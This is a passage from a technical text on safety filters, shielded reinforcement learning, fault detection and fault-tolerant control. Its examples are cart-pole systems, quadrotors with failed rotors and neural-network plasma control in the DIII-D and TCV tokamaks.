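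The remaining delay matters more on a faster plant. D can lag a sudden gust by 0.1 s, and in that time an error on the pole grows by 37%. The designer of a pole filter would need to set a minimum value for D, large enough for the strongest gust that could arrive between updates.

### A shield built on a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, combine shielding with a model learned during training. At each step, the shield predicts where the plant will go if it takes the policy's command once and then follows the backup for N steps. The Gaussian processes give a mean and a spread for each predicted state, which define ellipsoids that grow over the prediction. The shield accepts the command only if every ellipsoid lies inside the constraints and the plant ends in a set that it never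 leaves under the backup.

The failure probabilities of individual checks add up over a run, as they did for Hirano and Tsukamoto's flapping-wing drone, so a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per check guarantees that a 1,000-step run is safe with at least 90% probability. Computing the ellipsoids directly avoids sampling, which would need about 46,000 simulations per check, all without a failure, to establish that tolerance with 99% confidence. The theorem assumes that the Gaussian processes have accurate error bars and that the predicted states are roughly normally distributed.

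At the end of training, the shielded policies were safe in every test run on all ten simulated tasks. Two standard reinforcement learning methods that only penalise violations were safe on few of them. On seven tasks, the shielded policy also earned or tied for the highest reward among the methods with no violations. It earned much less on a cart-pole task that rewarded moving at a set speed, scoring 31 while the two penalty methods scored 152 and 171 but sometimes dropped the pole. The shielded agent also had some violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data, and these could have damaged a real machine.

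The hardest task was a simulated one-legged hopper with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controlled the robot throughout. The robot scored 1,000 out of 1,000 "healthy" steps by staying upright, but it never hopped forward. Goodall and Belardinelli reasonably conclude that the method depends on the quality of the backup and the size of the set it can hold. Both must exist in advance, and for the hopper they came from linearising the simulator. The method therefore learns the dynamics away from the target but needs a decent model near it.

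### Training with the filter and deploying without it

A barrier filter can also be used only during training, as in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025). The filter corrects each unsafe command, and the reward penalises the policy for breaking the barrier condition and for choosing commands far from the corrected ones. When there is a single condition on a velocity command, the correction can be computed without a solver, using a formula like the one that Cirrincione and Fagiolini applied to their arm's torques.

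They tested the parts separately on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained behind the filter without the penalty learned to rely on the filter, and when run without it did worse than a policy that had never had one. Anyone who plans to remove a filter should therefore also train the policy to avoid triggering it. Without a filter at run time, the policy trained with the reward alone succeeded 91.9% of the time, against 92.7% for the policy trained with both the reward and the filter, a difference too small to distinguish with 1,000 layouts. The training filter helped more when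 random disturbances acted on the robot, raising success from 87.6% to 91.7%.

Policies trained with barriers also ran without a filter on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The robot walked around obstacles even when the operator's command would have driven it into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier. The barriers covered the distance to an obstacle and the distance from the swinging foot to the next stair, but not balance, which the policy learned from ordinary rewards.

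The main argument for removing the filter is that it acts on an estimate of the state, which is noisy on a walking robot. For the pole, an error of 0.02 rad in z changes the command that the filter requires by 0.5 m/s², as much as the whole allowance for the push. A policy trained on noisy observations can learn to leave some margin for such errors. Removing the filter also saves computing time on the robot, and Yang and colleagues argue that a policy unaware of its filter tends to behave too cautiously.

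The argument for keeping the filter is stronger when a fall would do serious damage. Removing it raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, even though the test conditions resembled those in training. Without the filter, the policy also has no protection in states that training never covered. A network's output is least predictable in those states, while a barrier condition still applies because it is a formula. The robot tests did not include a filtered policy for comparison, so it is unknown whether noise would have made the filter work poorly. A designer can also allow for noise by tightening the limit, from 0.25 to 0.23 rad for the pole.

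For an unstable plant, the best default seems to be training with both the filter and the penalty, then keeping the filter after training. The policy rarely triggers the filter, so keeping it has little downside. Where the state estimate is too poor to act on, the filter can still log each command it would have changed, without changing it.

### How filters fail

A filter that switches only at the boundary can make the motor jump back and forth, which is called chattering. If a faulty policy always commands zero, the plant drifts to the limit, the backup pushes it back at 3 m/s², the policy resumes, and the cycle repeats. One remedy is to return control to the policy only when z is well inside the limit, say below 0.1 rad. The barrier filter avoids the jumps because its requirement rises smoothly. With the same policy and no actual push, z settles at 0.218 rad under a steady command of 2.14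 m/s².

*Infeasible constraints.* That steady command keeps the pole up, but if the cart has 1 m of track left, it runs off the end in about a second. Adding a second barrier for the track doesn't solve this by itself, because the two barriers can conflict. Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s and is 0.2 m from the end. It must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, so a ≤ −2.5. If z is also 0.2 rad, the pole needs a ≥ 1.68, and no command meets both conditions. Without a rule for this case, the optimisation returns no answer.

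Schoellig and colleagues describe the usual repair, a *soft constraint*. The filter may exceed a limit by some amount ε, but incurs a penalty of c₁ε + c₂ε². If the problem is convex and c₁ is large enough, the filter exceeds a limit only when no command meets all the limits. The weights then determine which failure happens, which matters because hitting a padded stop may be much better than dropping the pole. A better remedy is to compute one safe set for the cart and pole together, so that the filter starts braking long before the limits conflict. This computation is still feasible on a grid with four state variables.

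Suppose commands take 0.1 s to reach the wheels and the push of 0.5 m/s² acts throughout. The backup's first command must reach the wheels before z passes 0.255 rad. If the cart is idle during the delay, the monitor has to switch at 0.173 rad. If a faulty policy is accelerating the cart the wrong way at full effort, the monitor has to switch at 0.090 rad. A monitor whose threshold assumes an idle cart would therefore switch too late to recover from the faulty policy.

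A backup controller can fail because it relies on the same wrong model as the filter. The filter, its predictions and its backup usually share one set of numbers for the pole's length and the motor's strength. These numbers leave out the hidden protection circuit, which cuts the motor to 1 m/s² after 0.2 s at full effort. From z = 0.25 rad, the backup a = 2gz needs full effort for 0.32 s. The circuit trips when z is still 0.20 rad, and the weakened motor can save the pole only if z is below 0.102 rad. The backup succeeds every time in simulation because the simulation has no circuit. A policy that stays near upright might never trip the circuit, so the fault might appear only when the backup tries to save the pole.

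If no bench test has found the circuit beforehand, the monitor can still test the bound it depends on during operation. The measured motion implies a push of

w = a − g(z − z'/λ),

and a tripped circuit shows up here too, as a large apparent push. If w stays above 0.5 m/s² for several samples, the limit of 0.25 rad is no longer valid, and the monitor should move it inward and raise an alarm before the pole gets there.

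## Handling a failure the policy was not trained for

After an alarm signals that the motor has weakened, something must still keep the pole up, but no controller was designed for the changed plant. Whether a controller can succeed depends on what can be assumed about the change.

### Why some assumption is always needed

Take the simplest unstable plant whose input may have reversed, as if somebody had rewired the motor backwards during a repair:

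x' = x + bu, with b equal to +1 or −1.

The feedback u = kx gives x' = (1 + bk)x. This decays for b = +1 only if k < −1, and for b = −1 only if k > 1. Every gain that stabilises one plant therefore makes the other diverge faster than it would with no control. A neural network that receives only the current x has the same problem, because at x = 0.5 it must output less than −0.5 for one plant and more than 0.5 for the other.

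A controller with memory can find the sign by trying. Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could do this, and Nussbaum disproved the conjecture, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give the law in its simplest form:

u = N(k)x, k' = x², for example with N(k) = k·sin√k.

As k rises, the gain swings between positive and negative, each time further, until one swing brings x to zero. To see why this must happen, multiply the plant's equation by x, replace x² with k' and integrate:

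½x² = ½x(0)² + k − k(0) + b∫N dk.

If k grew without bound, the integral would reach large enough positive and negative values to make the right-hand side negative at some point, for either sign of b. The left-hand side is a square and can't be negative, so k stays bounded and x converges to zero.

The proof allows commands of any size. Starting from x = 0.5 and k = 0, x peaks at 1.25 if b is −1 and at 8.3 if b is +1. With the input limited to |u| ≤ 1, no command can bring the plant back once |x| passes 1. The gain k can only rise, like the drifting gain in Rohrs's counterexample, so a steady disturbance would eventually give N the wrong sign again.

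### How little time there is

If the input reverses at x = 0.5, halfway to the recoverable limit, while the controller is applying a full command, then x' = x + 1 and x reaches the limit of 1 after ln(2/1.5) = 0.29 time units. For the pole, x is z divided by 0.306 rad and a time unit is 1/λ, so the pole can no longer be recovered after 0.09 s.

The controller can learn the sign faster than that, because after a single 20 ms sample z differs by 0.04 rad between a healthy motor and a reversed one. But if the corrected command takes another 0.1 s to reach the wheels, it arrives too late. A gentler command helps a little. Half effort is just enough to hold the pole still at this z with a healthy motor, and if the motor reverses during half effort, the controller has 0.13 s to correct the command. A correction after 0.12 s is barely in time.

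The table gives the time from each of two failures until no motor of this size could save the pole. In one, the motor goes dead, and in the other it reverses while the policy a = 2gz keeps running.

| z when the fault occurs | Dead motor | Reversed motor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.153 rad | 0.22 s | 0.09 s |
| 0.05 rad | 0.58 s | 0.21 s |
| 0.01 rad | 1.09 s | 0.38 s |

When a motor is reversed, feedback makes a small error grow three times as fast as it would without feedback. Switching the motor off at the first sign of a reversal therefore gives the controller more time to determine which direction to push.

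For any failure, the requirement is

time to detect + time to choose a response + time for it to act < time until the state leaves the recoverable set.

The recoverable set on the right is the one that remains after the fault. When the cart's hidden protection circuit trips, the limit on z drops from 0.306 to 0.102 rad at once. A pole at 0.15 rad is lost at that moment, however good the detector. Recovery then has four steps:

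1. Detect that something has changed, and if possible what.
2. Recompute which states and manoeuvres are still recoverable.
3. Choose a response, either one prepared in advance or one worked out on the spot.
4. Give up goals in a fixed order, the least important first.

### Detecting the fault

A *residual monitor* compares the plant's motion with the model's prediction, as the check on the apparent push w did. Its threshold determines how many false alarms it raises and how quickly it detects a failure. If sensor noise gives w a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² and the alarm threshold is 1.0 m/s², noise alone crosses the threshold about every 50 s at 50 samples per second. Waiting for three crossings in a row cuts false alarms to about one in eight years, if the noise is independent from sample to sample. It also adds 0.04 s to the detection time, during which an uncontrolled error on the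 pole grows by 13%.

Measuring an actuator's health directly can be much quicker. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare each motor's measured speed with its commanded speed and declare a failure when the ratio falls to 20%. A motor that has lost its propeller still spins normally, so they also estimate the missing thrust from the drone's measured motion and attribute it to individual rotors. They declare a propeller lost when a rotor's missing thrust exceeds 80% of its maximum. A rotor normally produces much less thrust than that in hover, so this check probably can't detect the loss until the controller has sped up the bare motor to compensate.

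Each fault was tested in 20 simulated flights on a figure-eight course. The detector used for comparison is an observer from earlier work, which was also paired with a predictive controller. The tilt column is a rough calculation from the drone's size, mass and inertia. It assumes the drone is hovering when one rotor loses all thrust and the other three don't react.

| Fault | Detector | Time to detect | Uncorrected tilt by then | Flights recovered |
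|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor stopped | Speed check | 0.028 s | 1° | 100% |
| Propeller lost | Thrust estimate | 0.184 s | 50° | 90% |
| Motor stopped | Rival observer | 0.225 s | 74° | 70% |
| Propeller lost | Rival observer | 0.253 s | 94° | 60% |

The share of recovered flights falls steadily as detection takes longer. Neither method missed a fault or raised a false alarm, so the lost flights came from late or inadequate responses.

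Some faults grow or fluctuate instead of striking at once. Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, treats each fault as an extra unknown state and estimates it alongside the drone's motion. If the fault changes by at most δ per time step, the estimation error after k steps satisfies

|e_k| ≤ Mρᵏ|e₀| + Mδ/(1 − ρ),

where M and ρ < 1 depend on the estimator's gains. The remaining error is proportional to the speed at which the fault changes. A sudden fault acts like a new starting error e₀. With the slowest of Wafi's estimator settings, ρ = 0.75, such an error shrinks to about a tenth in eight samples, or 0.16 s at 50 samples per second. The estimator can't separate more faults than there are measurements, which is four here.

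The controller subtracts the estimated faults from its commands and sensor readings. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on yaw alone, without faults, also controlled roll and pitch. In simulation, the drone kept tracking its targets when all four actuator channels lost half their effectiveness at once. Subtraction works only while the actuators can deliver the correction, so it suits weakened rotors better than one that has failed completely. Wafi has not yet tested the approach on hardware.

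A *novelty detector* compares the policy's inputs with the data the policy was trained on. It doesn't need a list of possible faults, but it may flag harmless states and miss a dangerous fault that doesn't produce unusual states at first. For example, a nearly upright pole whose motor has lost 40% of its strength moves almost normally until something pushes it.

### Warnings before control is lost

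Gradual damage leaves another trace. A controlled plant near instability recovers slowly from small disturbances, so successive measurements become more alike. The usual indicator is the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between each sample and the next. If the motor delivers a fraction κ of the command under a = 2gz, z decays at a rate of (2κ − 1)λ. The correlation between samples 20 ms apart is

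exp(−(2κ − 1) · λ · 0.02),

which is 0.94 for a healthy motor, 0.97 at κ = 0.75 and 1 at κ = 0.5, where the policy stops being able to hold the pole. An estimate from one second of data has an error of about 0.04, too large to tell the first two apart. Cutting the error to 0.01 takes about 20 s.

van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, tested the indicator on a simulated cart-pole by multiplying gravity's torque on the pole by a factor d. They ran 100 simulations for each value, with a predictive controller that knew d but not the motor's lag.

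| d | Runs in which the pole fell | Mean angle error | Median autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.0029 rad | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0024 rad | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0.0028 rad | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0.0103 rad | 0.83 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.544 rad | not meaningful |

At d = 2.0, the pole was as steady as at d = 0.5, but the autocorrelation had already risen.

In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) tested the indicator, computed from rotor speeds, on real damage. They flew a quadrotor 247 times with 0%, 10% or 15% of a propeller blade cut off. With about 30% cut off, the drone consistently shot upwards out of control, and in demanding flight this sometimes happened at 15%. A value from a flight with 10% damage exceeded a value from a healthy flight 59% of the time, rising to 76% at 15% damage. The trend is statistically clear, but a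 single reading would make a poor alarm at 10% damage, because 59% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The indicator also needs a baseline from the healthy system, and it does not show what caused a problem or how close the system is to failure. It did detect unintended weaknesses. Damage to the rear rotors raised the indicator more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery is at the back.

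In the 2026 tests, cutting the blades of one rotor on the same kind of drone reduced that rotor's thrust by 21.5%. The drone could still hover, but it lost control on all five figure-eight flights and crashed on three. The indicator was already high during hover. In simulation, the drone had lost control on every figure-eight only at 80% thrust loss and on a faster course. The simulator did not include the vibration that damaged blades cause. Zhou and colleagues tested their meta-learned MAVEN policy by weakening a rotor with a smaller but intact propeller, which is therefore probably a milder test than a broken one.

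None of this helps with a sudden break, because the plant never passes through the slow stage. Van Beers and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using the indicator alongside fault detection, not in place of it.

### Recomputing what the plant can still do

If one rotor on a quadrotor stops, the diagonally opposite one must nearly stop too, or it would tip the drone over. The other two carry the weight, and because they turn the same way, their reaction torques add up and spin the drone. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the spin reached 11 rad/s, nearly two turns per second.

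With only two rotors lifting, the available thrust halves. If all four can lift r times the drone's weight, the largest sideways acceleration at constant height falls from g√(r² − 1) to g√(r²/4 − 1), ignoring air drag. For r = 3.5, it drops from 3.4g to 1.4g. At r = 2 the drone can only just hover, and below 2 it comes down. The path planner in their system applies a more cautious version of this limit as soon as the detector reports a failure, so it stops planning turns the drone can no longer make.

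That formula requires knowing which part failed. Shafa, Meng and Ornik, in *Reachable Predictive Control*, deal with an abrupt change whose nature is unknown. Their controller makes small test movements to measure the plant's drift f and input effect G at its current state x₀. It needs limits L_f and L_G on how quickly these can change with the state. The *guaranteed reachable set* contains the states that the controller can reach under every plant consistent with the measurements and limits. For the directly driven states, the plant can move in any direction at a speed of at least

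b − |f(x₀)| − (L_f + L_G) · (distance from x₀),

where b is the weakest push that full input gives in any direction. For the pole's z, this speed at the current state is λ(a_max/g − |z|), which is positive exactly when the motor can still save the pole. After the protection circuit trips, a test movement would reveal the new limit of 0.102 rad without any knowledge of the circuit.

In the demonstration, a simulated ground vehicle crossed dirt, gravel and grass without a model, stayed between 2.2 and 2.8 m/s and hit no obstacles. Each 0.1 s step took about 0.081 s to compute. That delay is acceptable for a slow vehicle, but an uncontrolled error on the pole would grow by 29% in the same time. The theory requires the directly driven states to evolve independently of the others, and Shafa and colleagues leave other plants to future work. A fault that breaks the assumed limits on f and G would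 also void the guarantee.

### Choosing a response and giving up goals

A damaged plant often can't do everything it did before, so the controller needs an order of priorities. A quadrotor's controller should give up yaw first, because the drone can fly to a point whichever way it faces, and position next. It should keep control of roll and pitch the longest, because a drone that can't aim its thrust can't hold its position either. A cart-pole controller should give up returning the cart to the centre of the track before it gives up balancing the pole. Zhou and colleagues' controller separates the tilt error from the yaw error so that it can give up yaw first. It still took nearly 3 s to steady roll and pitch after a simulated failure.

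A single controller can be designed to handle all the listed faults without a detector. *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) describes a controller that treats a lost rotor as a disturbance, estimates it and redistributes the commands among the rotors. In outdoor flights, a hovering quadcopter recovered from the loss of one rotor and kept flying after losing two or three, with no information about the fault. However, when Zhou and colleagues simulated a rotor failure during take-off, the drone crashed with both this method and the rival observer. With their own detector, which found the failure within 0.02 s, it took off successfully.

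**Switching to a prepared controller.** A system can switch to a backup controller prepared for the specific fault, which extends the Simplex arrangement to several backups. In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026) prove that a drone with three working rotors stays on a given path if it starts on the path with a suitable attitude and velocity. Their controller computes thrust directly from the path equations, while an earlier design also had to measure thrust and its rate of change. The proof assumes that the controller learns of the failure reliably and at once, and the tilt estimates above suggest how much a delay could matter. The model also puts no upper limit on thrust or torque, and they tested the controller only in simulation.

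Zhou and colleagues took the switching approach furthest on hardware. They fitted a 1.15 kg drone with plates on its landing gear to slow its spin after a rotor failure, because fast rotation distorts the laser scans it uses to navigate. With one rotor failed, the drone flew autonomously through cluttered rooms and a forest.

Reinforcement learning can also produce the backup controller. In *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025) trained controllers in simulation for a quadcopter that has just lost a propeller at a height of 100 m. They rewarded holding height when the yaw rate was below 10 rad/s and slowing the spin when it was above that. The best policy briefly shuts down the two main lifting rotors and runs the rotor opposite the lost propeller at full speed. The quadcopter loses some height and then climbs back.

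This policy, found by dynamic programming, hovered for 3,000 s according to the results section, but the conclusion says 10 minutes. After 130,000 training episodes, a neural policy hovered for about 170 s, the length of an episode. The simulation ignores aerodynamic forces, and the spin kept increasing until the controller acted. Air drag limits the spin of a real drone, so part of this manoeuvre may solve a problem that the simulator created. The policies were trained on this exact fault, so the results support preparing a response in advance, but give little indication of how a policy handles a fault it was not trained on.

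Some methods re-identify the plant while it runs, such as the guaranteed reachable set and Wafi's fault estimates. Neither of these has been tested on hardware. The MAVEN policy of Zhou and colleagues did compensate in real flight for the thrust lost to a smaller propeller, but that fault was partial and present from take-off. *Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025) describes tests of a sudden but temporary failure, in which the experimenters switched off all four rotors in mid-air for 1 to 3 s and then let a learned policy restart them. The drone recovered in all 13 trials, even when it was tumbling fast, but 13 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 21%. All four rotors worked again afterwards, so the trials measured recovery from a bad state on a healthy plant. The drone's height limited the time it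 had to recover, since without air drag it would fall 5 m in 1 s and 44 m in 3 s.

### Preparing for listed faults or adapting online

Prepared responses are fast, and engineers can test each one in advance, but they cover only the faults on the list. That list grows quickly if faults can combine, since 20 single faults make 190 pairs. Online adaptation covers more faults, but it needs test movements, spare control authority and time, which are all limited when a plant can no longer be recovered after 0.2 s.

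Adaptive methods also depend on certain conditions, though these are often unstated, as they were for the X-15-3's controller. The method of Shafa and colleagues requires limits on how quickly the plant's behaviour changes with its state, and Nussbaum's law requires unlimited input.

For a fast unstable plant, prepared responses should therefore come first, and adaptation should wait until the plant is steady enough to allow test movements. As with randomisation in training, the list of failures is shorter and covers more if it names effects instead of causes. Each actuator can be dead, weak, stuck or reversed, and each sensor can be missing, frozen or biased. The cart has one motor and sensors for position and angle, so its list has ten entries.

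Keeping the pole near upright in normal use also helps with faults that aren't on the list. Reducing z from 0.153 to 0.05 rad more than doubles the time available in both columns of the earlier table. Flying higher also gives a drone more time. The engineer can measure the remaining delay on the tethered machine by triggering faults at random moments and recording how long the correct command takes to reach the motor. Somebody who did not write the fault list should choose some of those faults.

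## A worked case: controlling plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak holds a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. At such temperatures the gas is a plasma, which conducts electricity, so magnetic fields can keep it off the walls. One set of coils makes a field that runs the long way round the ring-shaped vessel. A current through the plasma, up to 2 million amperes in DIII-D, adds a field that runs the short way round. Other coils control the plasma's position and shape, while microwaves and beams of fast atoms heat it. An experiment, or *shot*, usually lasts seconds. The plasma current ramps up, stays level (the *flat top*) and ramps down.

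Operators stretch the plasma vertically because a tall cross-section keeps its heat better. But if the plasma moves up or down off centre, the field that stretches it pulls it further in the same direction, so the plasma is unstable, like the pole on the cart.

### Three ways to lose the plasma

The table ranks the failure modes from best to worst modelled. The ITER and DIII-D figures are based on sample growth rates from Wai and colleagues.

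| Failure mode | What the equations cover | Time available | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drift | the forces on the plasma and the currents in coils and walls | an error doubles in 35 to 140 ms in ITER, 2 to 7 ms in DIII-D and 0.5 ms in a very tall plasma in TCV, a Swiss tokamak | the plasma hits the top or bottom of the vessel and disrupts |
| Tearing mode | where it can start, but not reliably when | 0.5 s from onset to disruption in one DIII-D shot | lost pressure, often a disruption |
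| Disruption | some of its many causes | milliseconds once it starts | heat and force on the vessel |

The nominal model for vertical drift combines the Grad–Shafranov equation, which balances the magnetic force on the plasma against its pressure, with circuit equations for the coils and the vessel wall. It is good enough for designing controllers, but its main weakness is its estimate of the drift's growth rate, because the plasma's shape and distance from the wall are never exactly as planned.

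A tearing mode starts on a surface inside the plasma where the magnetic field lines close on themselves. The lines there can break and rejoin into "magnetic islands" that let heat leak out. Lines on the q = 2 surface close after two trips the long way round for every trip the short way, and *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) describes tearing there as the most common kind. Simulations that predict when a surface will tear are far too slow for control, so learning from data has most to offer here.

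A disruption is the final loss of control, in which the plasma dumps its heat and current into the machine. Rea (2026) traces disruptions to plasmas pushed close to their operating limits and to control faults. The causes include tearing, vertical drift and hardware failure, and nobody can list them all in advance.

### What linear controllers do well

DIII-D's standard system has two magnetic control loops. The fast one runs 20,000 times a second, estimates the plasma's height from a weighted sum of magnetic sensor readings and corrects the height. The slower one runs 4,000 times a second, reconstructs the plasma's boundary from the sensor readings, compares it with target points and adjusts 18 shaping coils. Both use PID control, in which the command depends on the error, its running total and its rate of change.

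These loops work because operators compute the coil currents for the planned plasma beforehand. The feedback then only has to correct small deviations, for which the forces are nearly proportional to the error. A different shape needs new currents and new gains, and a plasma that changes during the shot needs a schedule for switching between gains.

People also choose the targets. In a DIII-D shot reported in 2024, a conventional controller was set to hold the plasma's normalised pressure at 2.3. A tearing mode started at 2.6 s, and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 s. The target was too high for that plasma, and nothing in the control loop could lower it.

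### Learning to hold the shape

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced all these loops on TCV with one neural network. They trained it entirely in a simulator built on the Grad–Shafranov equation. They randomised the plasma's pressure, current profile and resistance within ranges taken from past experiments, and added sensor noise and delays. The simulator was unreliable in some known regions, so they ended any episode that entered one and gave it a large penalty.

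The policy read 92 magnetic and current measurements and set the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy at a preset time. In a basic test shot, the typical error was 0.5% in plasma current and 0.75 cm in shape. The policy also held a very tall plasma with an instability growth rate above 1,400 per second. At that rate, an error grows by 15% between commands, and there was no slower control loop to correct the policy's mistakes.

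In one variant, Degrave and colleagues rewarded the controller only for the right plasma position and current. The trained controller produced a squat plasma with no vertical instability. This was a sensible solution to the stated problem, but such a plasma keeps its heat less well.

TCV's power supplies can stick at zero when a coil's current changes sign, a hardware fault that the simulator left out. Penalising currents near zero taught the policy to apply more voltage to get past the sign change. This remedy depended on someone noticing the fault first.

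The evidence for this controller's safety is a short record of tests. Degrave and colleagues leave robustness analysis to future work. A proof would be hard to get because the certified regions described earlier stopped at eight dimensions, while this policy takes 92 measurements plus its targets as input.

In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to DIII-D. Their policy maps raw sensor readings to commands for the 18 shaping coils every 0.25 ms, without reconstructing the plasma's boundary. Training took less than a day on 512 processor threads. The standard system started each shot, and the policy took over partway through.

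The policies from the first round of training drifted when the heating was stronger than in training. In one shot the plasma swelled towards the outer wall, and the policy's total coil current was 15% too low. The simulated plasmas had mostly been cooling down, so the training had covered too little of the high-pressure range. For the second round, Subbotin and colleagues kept the simulated plasma's pressure constant within each episode but varied it widely between episodes. The new policies held the shape to within about 1.5 cm and the centre to within 1 cm, even while the heating power changed.

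The height of the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself and the exhaust leaves, had a larger error, typically 4 cm. That height depends on the current near the plasma's edge, which the training did not control. Each error therefore came from a quantity that varied less in the simulator than on the real machine.

The 20 kHz vertical loop stayed on as a safeguard in the first test. In the next shot, the operators switched it off at 3 s, and control quality did not change for the rest of the shot. This is encouraging, but the published error statistics cover only the last 0.1 s of control in each of 11 shots. Each policy also works with only one coil wiring, and operators sometimes change the wiring between experiments.

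Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a power plant should treat any operation outside the training range as a failure and trigger its protection system. This rule would be useful, but the policy is only expected to work within that range, and nobody has proved that it does. More recently, *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping at TCV with another neural controller and leaves routine use to future work.

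### Steering away from a tearing mode

Shape control has a good simulator, but tearing does not. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, therefore trained their policy on a learned model that predicts the plasma's normalised pressure β and its "tearability" T, an estimated likelihood of tearing, 25 ms ahead. The reward was

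R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

With the threshold k at 0.5 and a pressure of 2.0, the reward is 2.0 when the predicted risk T is 0.4 and −0.1 when T is 0.6. Raising the pressure therefore increases the policy's reward only while T stays below k.

On DIII-D, the policy set only the total beam power and the plasma's triangularity (how D-shaped its cross-section is). The conventional system converted these into coil currents and powers for eight beams, and it continued to handle all fast control.

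With k = 0.5 and k = 0.7, the plasma lasted to the planned end of the flat top, although at 0.7 the estimated risk was high for much of the shot. The most cautious setting, k = 0.2, failed. A large instability appeared at 5.5 s. The model could have forecast it 300 ms before the disruption, and the policy commanded less beam power, but the power was already at its lower limit. Operators had set that limit to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state, and the policy had been trained without it.

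A run-time limit that was absent from training therefore blocked the response that might have saved the plasma. The remedy is to include the limit in the simulator, as with the safety filters described earlier. Seo and colleagues tested each threshold in only one shot, which is very little evidence of safety. T is the output of a fitted model, and keeping it below 0.5 does not guarantee any particular failure rate.

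### PACMAN

Each of these projects built its own software around one controller. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nuclear Fusion*, July 2026) describes a common framework, PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), developed at Princeton. PACMAN checks the sensor data, runs the learned models, passes their outputs to controllers, and limits the commands before sending them on. A cycle typically takes about 20 ms (Nuclear News, *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, 2026).

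That is too slow to control vertical drift, because an error in DIII-D's vertical position would grow between 7-fold and 3,000-fold in 20 ms. Rothstein and colleagues rule out using PACMAN for this. PACMAN sets heating, gas and targets, while separate, faster loops hold the plasma in place. The table shows the five experiments.

| Experiment | Learned part | Actuators | Model's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
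| Pressure control | a policy trained in a simulator | beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms |
| Tearing avoidance | an estimate of tearing risk | microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms |
| Prediction of energy bursts at the plasma's edge | an estimate of burst risk, sent to a separate controller | none directly | 0.2 ms |
| Control of waves that fast particles excite | a wave detector, followed by a proportional rule | beams | 0.65 ms |
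| Control of density and rotation | a model for a predictive controller | beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

In the tearing experiment, a model trained on past shots estimates the probability of tearing within a chosen time, much as medical statisticians estimate survival times. When the risk passes 10%, a mirror turns to aim one of the machine's microwave sources at the q = 2 surface, where the microwaves drive a current that steadies the plasma. A second source is aimed there at 20%, and more sources follow at higher risks.

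Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained the model on 6,050 DIII-D shots, of which 1,476 had tearing modes. Given one case that led to tearing and one that did not, it assigns the first a higher risk about 85% of the time. Warnings must come early because redirecting the microwaves and changing the plasma takes around 200 ms. Nuclear News quotes a warning time of about 200 ms, which would leave almost no margin, but in past shots most of the correct warnings came more than 500 ms ahead.

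In an 11-shot experiment, the model predicted nine shots correctly. In the other two, a different instability triggered the tearing, and none of the model's inputs could reveal it. Three shots with active control stayed free of tearing in conditions that had produced it before. If the shots were independent, two wrong predictions in 11 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 47%, and three controlled shots without tearing would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The evidence for the probability the model outputs is therefore again a short record of tests.

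PACMAN's built-in protection is simple. Its last stage keeps gas flow, beam power, microwave power, mirror angles and some coil currents within fixed limits, whatever the model's output. If a sensor reading fails its check, the models that need it don't run and their controllers send no command. If two controllers send different requests for the same actuator, PACMAN passes on neither and alerts the operators.

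These rules protect the hardware from extreme commands. They are weaker than the safety filters described earlier because they don't check whether the plasma can still be saved after a command. Rothstein and colleagues concede that doing nothing is sometimes more dangerous than a bad action, and they suggest adding default responses such as a prepared shutdown. That seems the most urgent improvement for an unstable plant, since a sensor is quite likely to fail just when the plasma is in trouble.

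### Ramping the plasma down

Shutting down the plasma is itself risky. The highest density a plasma can hold is roughly proportional to its current, so lowering the current too quickly pushes the plasma over that limit. Changing its shape during shutdown can make it vertically unstable.

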